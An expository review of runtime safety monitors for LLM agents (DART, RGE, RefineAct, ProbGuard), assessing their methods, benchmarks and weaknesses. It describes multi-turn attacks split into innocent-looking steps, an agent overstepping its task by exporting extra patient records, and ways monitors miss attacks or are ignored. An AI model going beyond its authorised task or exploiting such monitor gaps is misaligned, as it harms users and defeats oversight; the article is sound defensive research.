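An attacker can split a harmful task into several innocent-looking requests, so that an agent first collects information and later sends it where it should not go. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes all three creators of AgentSpec, conclude that enforcing rules on single actions fails against such attacks.

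Their alternative, DART, monitors the model's internal state instead of its actions. Let h₀ be the list of numbers that represents the model's state before the conversation starts, and hᵢ₊₁ its state after the message or tool result numbered i. From recorded examples, the team computes a direction u in which the state tends to move during harmful conversations but not during benign ones. Each new piece of context gets the score

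rᵢ = (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ) · u,

and DART adds the scores up as the conversation proceeds. If the alarm threshold were 5, three messages scoring 2, 1 and 3 would set it off together, although none would do so alone. The difficulty is that harmless conversations also drift a little, and over many steps the drift can hide an attack. The team therefore removes from u the directions in which benign conversations usually move. On ASEval, a benchmark that hides harmful instructions in otherwise ordinary tasks, this raised the share of attacks caught from between 7% and 40%, depending on the model, to between 60% and 85%.

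On MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark of attacks split into parts, DART detected every attack on all six models tested, with false alarms in an average of 12% of benign conversations. Yet a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, down from 84% without a defence. DART responds to an alarm by adding a reminder to the conversation, which the model can ignore. AgentSpec has the same weakness when it makes the agent re-examine its plan, but not when it ends the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues decided against having DART stop the agent because that would also prevent it from finishing legitimate work. DART also needs access to the model's internal states, which companies that sell access to their models seldom give customers, and people can't read a direction in those states the way they can read a rule about money transfers.

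An agent can also go wrong without an obvious attack, by doing more than its user asked. An agent asked to run one query on patient records might export many more records. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), who are not part of Poskitt's group, argue in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* that AgentSpec checks whether an agent obeys its rules but not whether it is still doing the authorised task. The same export may be correct for one request and a serious breach for another, so a fixed ban would also block the correct export. AgentSpec's predicates do receive the user's request, so a rule writer could in principle compare the agent's actions with it, but would have to anticipate each way the task could grow.

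He and his co-authors built a monitor called RGE that estimates at every step whether the agent is staying within its role, whether it is pursuing the original goal, and whether it has evidence for what it does. A language model interprets each step, and fixed formulas turn the interpretation into a score and a decision. With its two larger models, RGE scored above 93% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, in each of three domains: desktop use, financial documents and clinical records. It did better than the adapted rule-based methods they compared it with.

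That comparison favours RGE to some extent. Poskitt and his colleagues assembled the test corpus themselves and defined its types of drift by the same three qualities that RGE measures. They also left out openly destructive commands, where rules are most useful. The results are good evidence that rules need to be supplemented on long tasks, but they don't show that RGE could replace rules. RGE also needs about one language model call per step, whereas AgentSpec needs a few milliseconds.

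Batole, Khomh and Rajan, in *RefineAct*, also check actions against a specification. They observe that LLM agents normally have none, so their tool derives one automatically from each user's request. This suits the patient-records example, where what is allowed depends on the request, but it makes the quality of the derivation critical. When o1 misread a guideline about pouring, people could find the mistake by reading ten rules before the robot started work. They have much less opportunity to catch mistakes in a specification that software writes anew for every request.

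## ProbGuard: predicting unsafe behaviour before it happens

Poskitt and his co-authors object that AgentSpec, their own tool, can act too late because its rules respond to a single action or change of state. A rule against hitting the car in front is of little use if it first applies when a collision is unavoidable. In their example, a car's passenger wants to reach the airport as quickly as possible. Several vehicles ahead, a truck brakes, and the gaps between the cars behind it shrink. The passenger's car still has room to slow down or change lanes, but it has not yet broken a rule, so a monitor that reacts only to violations does nothing.

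An AgentSpec user could handwrite a rule that fires earlier, such as when the gap falls below 30 metres, but would have to know in advance which signs of danger matter and how early they appear. ProbGuard instead estimates the danger from records of the agent's past behaviour. Wang and Wei, working with Poskitt and Jun Sun, released it in August 2025 as Pro2Guard and renamed it ProbGuard for ASE 2026, a conference on automated software engineering.

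### From recorded runs to a probability

Consider a household robot that must never leave a lit stove unattended. ProbGuard would work as follows.

1. An expert defines the unsafe state using predicates. Here, two are enough: "the stove is on" and "the agent is at the stove". The state is unsafe when the first is true and the second is false.
2. ProbGuard reduces every moment in the recorded traces to the values of these predicates, which gives four possible abstract states. It discards everything else, such as what is in the pan.
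3. It counts how often each state followed each other state and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.
4. While the agent runs, ProbGuard works out the current abstract state and the probability that the agent will never reach the unsafe state from there.
5. If this probability is below a chosen threshold, θ, ProbGuard intervenes. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

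The authors illustrate the counting with a state from which 31 of 184 recorded transitions lead to a particular next state, a probability of 31/184, or 16.85%. For the stove, the 184 transitions might begin with the stove off and the agent beside it, and the 31 might be the times it switched the stove on. Raw counts have a drawback. If a possible transition happens not to occur in the traces, its estimated probability is zero, and the model treats it as impossible. ProbGuard therefore adds 1 to the count of every valid transition:

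P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded transitions from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number from i, and kᵢ is the number of valid next states. An agent beside an unlit stove can stay as it is, switch the stove on or walk away, so kᵢ is 3. The estimate becomes 32/187, or 17.1%, and a valid transition that never occurred gets 1/187, about 0.5%. Reaching a lit, unattended stove from there would take two actions, so that transition is invalid and keeps a probability of zero.

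The risk at the next step is only part of the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent beside a lit stove stays there with probability 0.5 at each step, switches it off and finishes with probability 0.43, and walks away with probability 0.07. Let x be the chance that it ever leaves the stove burning. It may walk away now, or stay and face the same possibilities again, so

x = 0.07 + 0.5x, which gives x = 0.14.

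The eventual risk is twice the risk at the next step, and the predicted safety is 0.86. ProbGuard does this calculation for a whole chain using PRISM, an established program for analysing probabilistic models. The example works because the task can end. In a run with no end, a small constant risk at every step would make unsafe behaviour almost certain eventually, so such a run needs a limited horizon, which ProbGuard also allows.

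If θ is 0.9, a predicted safety of 0.86 triggers an intervention. ProbGuard can stop the agent, alert a person or add a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning contains the safety rule, the predicates used in the prediction and the estimated risk. The model uses this information to plan its next action.

Traffic laws often require a response within a time limit, and a single snapshot doesn't show how much time is left. For example, one of LawBreaker's formulas requires a car to start moving within 100 time steps once the light is green and nobody with priority is in the way. ProbGuard therefore adds a countdown to the state. The countdown starts when these conditions hold and the car is stationary, falls by one at each step, and ends if the car moves off. If it runs out, the model enters a permanent "violated" state. The time limit thus becomes a requirement never to reach that state,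 which ProbGuard can handle in the same way as the stove example.

### Warning times and false alarms in driving

The driving test used Apollo, which is not an LLM agent, in seven simulated scenarios known to produce violations. Wang and Wei and their co-authors measured the time between ProbGuard's first alarm and the violation. They let each violation happen, so the test doesn't show whether intervening would have prevented it. ProbGuard predicted the violations in all seven scenarios. The table compares its average warning time, in seconds, with that of REDriver, the group's earlier driving monitor, at the strictest of REDriver's three thresholds.

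| Scenario and rule | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | REDriver, threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Article 38 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Article 51 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| 3. No collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| 4. Article 51 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| 5. Article 51 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| 6. No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
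| 7. Article 53 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The paper's abstract cites the longest of these warnings, 38.66 seconds, which came from θ = 0.7. At that setting, ProbGuard also raised an alarm in 100% of safe runs, so its alarms couldn't be used to tell safe runs from unsafe ones. It flagged 75% of safe runs at θ = 0.5 and none at θ = 0.3.

ProbGuard should therefore be judged by its results at 0.3, which are mixed. The warning came more than six seconds before the violation in four scenarios, which is useful on a road, but less than a second before it in the other three. A single check takes about a tenth of a second, so the 0.01-second warning would arrive after the violation. The authors also suggest checking only every half second to a second to save computation, and at that rate the car could miss the 0.34-second warning too.

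Scenario 3, a difficult left turn, shows why the threshold matters. For a nearly stationary car with no pedestrian or priority vehicle ahead, ProbGuard estimated a collision risk of 47.15%, which is a predicted safety of about 0.53. With a priority vehicle ahead, the risk was 56.78% and the predicted safety about 0.43. A threshold of 0.3 flags neither state, 0.5 flags only the second, and 0.7 flags both. At 0.7, the monitor is therefore flagging the left turn itself, and it can do so long before any crash.

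The comparison with REDriver also depends on the threshold. At its loosest setting, 0.4, REDriver gave no advance warning in three scenarios. At 1.2, it warned earlier than ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two and equally early in two. But REDriver probably raises many false alarms at 1.2, since Sun and colleagues saw it alter lawful plans even at 1.0. A fair test would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate and compare warning times.

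One clear advantage of ProbGuard is that its score is easier to interpret. Robustness may be a distance in metres for one rule and a speed in km/h for another, so no single threshold suits both. Predicted safety, such as 0.86, uses the same scale for every rule.

### Safety and task completion in the household

The household test did use an LLM agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model that is old by 2026 standards. The agent carried out simulated tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark that AgentSpec also used.

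| Monitoring | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Without monitoring, every run ended either unsafely or with a task completed safely. At the strictest stopping threshold, ProbGuard halted 87% of runs before either outcome. The robot finished only about one task in ten, which is too few to be useful to most owners.

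Stopping runs at random would lose about 1.5 completed tasks for every unsafe run prevented, because completed tasks and unsafe runs occur in that ratio. ProbGuard's stopping mode lost between 0.9 and 1.3, depending on θ, so its predictions separated unsafe runs from safe ones only modestly better than chance.

Re-prompting worked much better, with 0.44 completed tasks lost for each unsafe run prevented. It was both safer and more productive than stopping at θ = 0.5. The paper's headline figures, a reduction in unsafe behaviour of up to 65.37% and task completion of up to 80.4%, come from re-prompting. Both are relative to the unmonitored agent, which completed 59.38% of its tasks. The re-prompted agent completed 47.74%, which is 80.4% of that rate but less than half of all tasks.

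ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than AgentSpec. The authors attribute this saving to ending unsafe runs earlier, but stopping any run early saves tokens, whether or not the run was dangerous. They compared token use but did not directly compare how many unsafe actions the two tools prevented. AgentSpec's hand-written rules had better figures in AgentSpec's own household test, but that test scored hazardous and safe tasks separately, so the two sets of results can't show which tool is safer.

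It is also unclear how much of the benefit of re-prompting comes from the content of the warning. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this question with newer agents in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Their predictions came from language models instead of Markov chains, so the results bear on ProbGuard only indirectly. In one condition, a guard blocked any action with an unfavourable prediction until the agent revised it. On digital office tasks, this raised the safety score of all four models tested. On household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful rose from 20.38% to 32.98% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three.

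Zhao and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the predictions. When they inverted them for one model on the office tasks, the safety score rose to 90.1 out of 100, compared with 85.1 for genuine predictions, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. A safety score can therefore rise because the agent does less. It would be worth running a similar experiment on ProbGuard, re-prompting the agent equally often but at random moments, to see how much of the improvement remains.

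Two practical findings from their study do favour ProbGuard. The agents seldom consulted the predictor on household tasks when doing so was optional, and GPT-5.6-Terra never did, whereas ProbGuard inserts its warning automatically. The blocking guard also used about three times as many tokens as an unguarded agent on household tasks and six times as many on office tasks. ProbGuard can calculate the risk of each abstract state in advance and look it up in 5 to 28 milliseconds, compared with about 430 milliseconds for a fresh calculation.

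### What the statistical guarantee requires

ProbGuard comes with a theorem about the accuracy of its learned model. Let p be the true probability that the agent stays safe and p̂ the estimate from the learned chain. The theorem guarantees that

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user chooses the permitted error, ε, and the permitted chance of a larger error, δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, the learned chain's estimate has at least a 90% chance of being within five percentage points of the true value. Computer scientists call this a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee.

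The error bound holds only if the traces contain enough visits to every abstract state. The required number comes from a 2020 result by Jun Sun and three other researchers. It grows with 1/ε², so halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the data needed. It also grows with how much small errors in single transitions can build up over a run. States that the agent rarely enters need the most traces to learn, and in a reasonably safe agent those include the states just before unsafe ones.

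Wang, Wei and their co-authors used only 30 traces per scenario in their experiments, but the guarantee would have needed between 185 and 1,016 for the driving scenarios and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks. ProbGuard could offer this guarantee with enough data, but the theorem gives no assurance about the probabilities in these tests.

If half of all runs end in a violation, the share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about nine percentage points. The two collision risks in the left-turn scenario, 47.15% and 56.78%, differ by only slightly more than that. The chain learns from every transition in a run, so its error may be somewhat smaller, but 30 runs are still too few to justify reporting the risks to two decimal places.

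Running a thousand driving simulations per scenario is feasible, but running an LLM agent a hundred thousand times for a single household task would be much harder to justify, particularly since a new model may behave differently and require new traces. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), by other researchers, also addresses guarantees for learned monitors. Its monitors converge to an ideal one, but convergence alone doesn't establish how good a monitor is after 30 runs.

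### What the abstract states leave out

More data would not remove the other main source of error. A DTMC assumes that the future depends only on the current state, and ProbGuard's states contain very little information. The driving tests used between 3 and 11 states before the countdown was added. Two robots might be standing beside a lit stove, one told to boil an egg and switch the stove off, the other told to start the soup and then clean the bathroom. They are in the same abstract state, so if ProbGuard uses one chain for both, it gives them the same risk, although the second is far more likely to walk away. We should expect such differences because a language model chooses its actions from the whole conversation. The authors acknowledge the problem and note that their guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by a poor choice of states.

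A better choice of states can restore some of the history. The countdown does this for deadlines, and *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) does it for data leaks. *SafetyDrift* also models LLM agents with a Markov chain, using five risk levels from "safe" to "violated" and 2,375 transitions from 285 traces. Its states track how much sensitive data the agent has been exposed to and how powerful its tools have become. Neither can decrease during a run, so the current state records what the agent has already seen. Dhodapkar and Pishori report testing the Markov assumption and consider it a reasonable approximation for these states. ProbGuard's stove predicates keep no such record, since the robot can switch the stove on and off repeatedly.

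ProbGuard still needs a person to choose its predicates. Poskitt and his co-authors present it as more automatic than AgentSpec because it builds the formal safety property itself from a definition of the unsafe state, but writing that definition is much of the work of writing an AgentSpec rule. An expert who specifies "the microwave is on and there is a fork inside" has supplied nearly everything the rule needs. ProbGuard also takes its predicates from this definition, so it can miss early signs of danger that the definition doesn't mention. For example, a pan about to boil dry doesn't affect the predicted risk from the stove unless an expert adds a predicate for it.

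Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, criticise ProbGuard for relying on such hand-crafted states. Their monitor uses a small neural network to learn its own summary of the run so far. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs and took 25 milliseconds per check. They set its alarm thresholds using runs known to be safe. To flag at most about 5% of safe runs, for instance, they would place the threshold just above the risk scores of the other 95%. ProbGuard's users could choose θ in the same way, and the driving results suggest that they should. If they adopted DreamGuard's learned summary, however, they would no longer be able to read why an alarm went off. With ProbGuard, they can see the predicates behind a prediction, and an expert who notices that one is missing can add it.

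ProbGuard's warnings can also make its predictions out of date, because it learns from an agent that receives no warnings, and the warnings then change how the agent behaves. A robot that has just read a warning about the stove may be much less likely to walk away, but the chain still gives it the old risk of 14% and may warn it again at the next step. The paper proposes updating the chain with new traces as the monitored agent runs.
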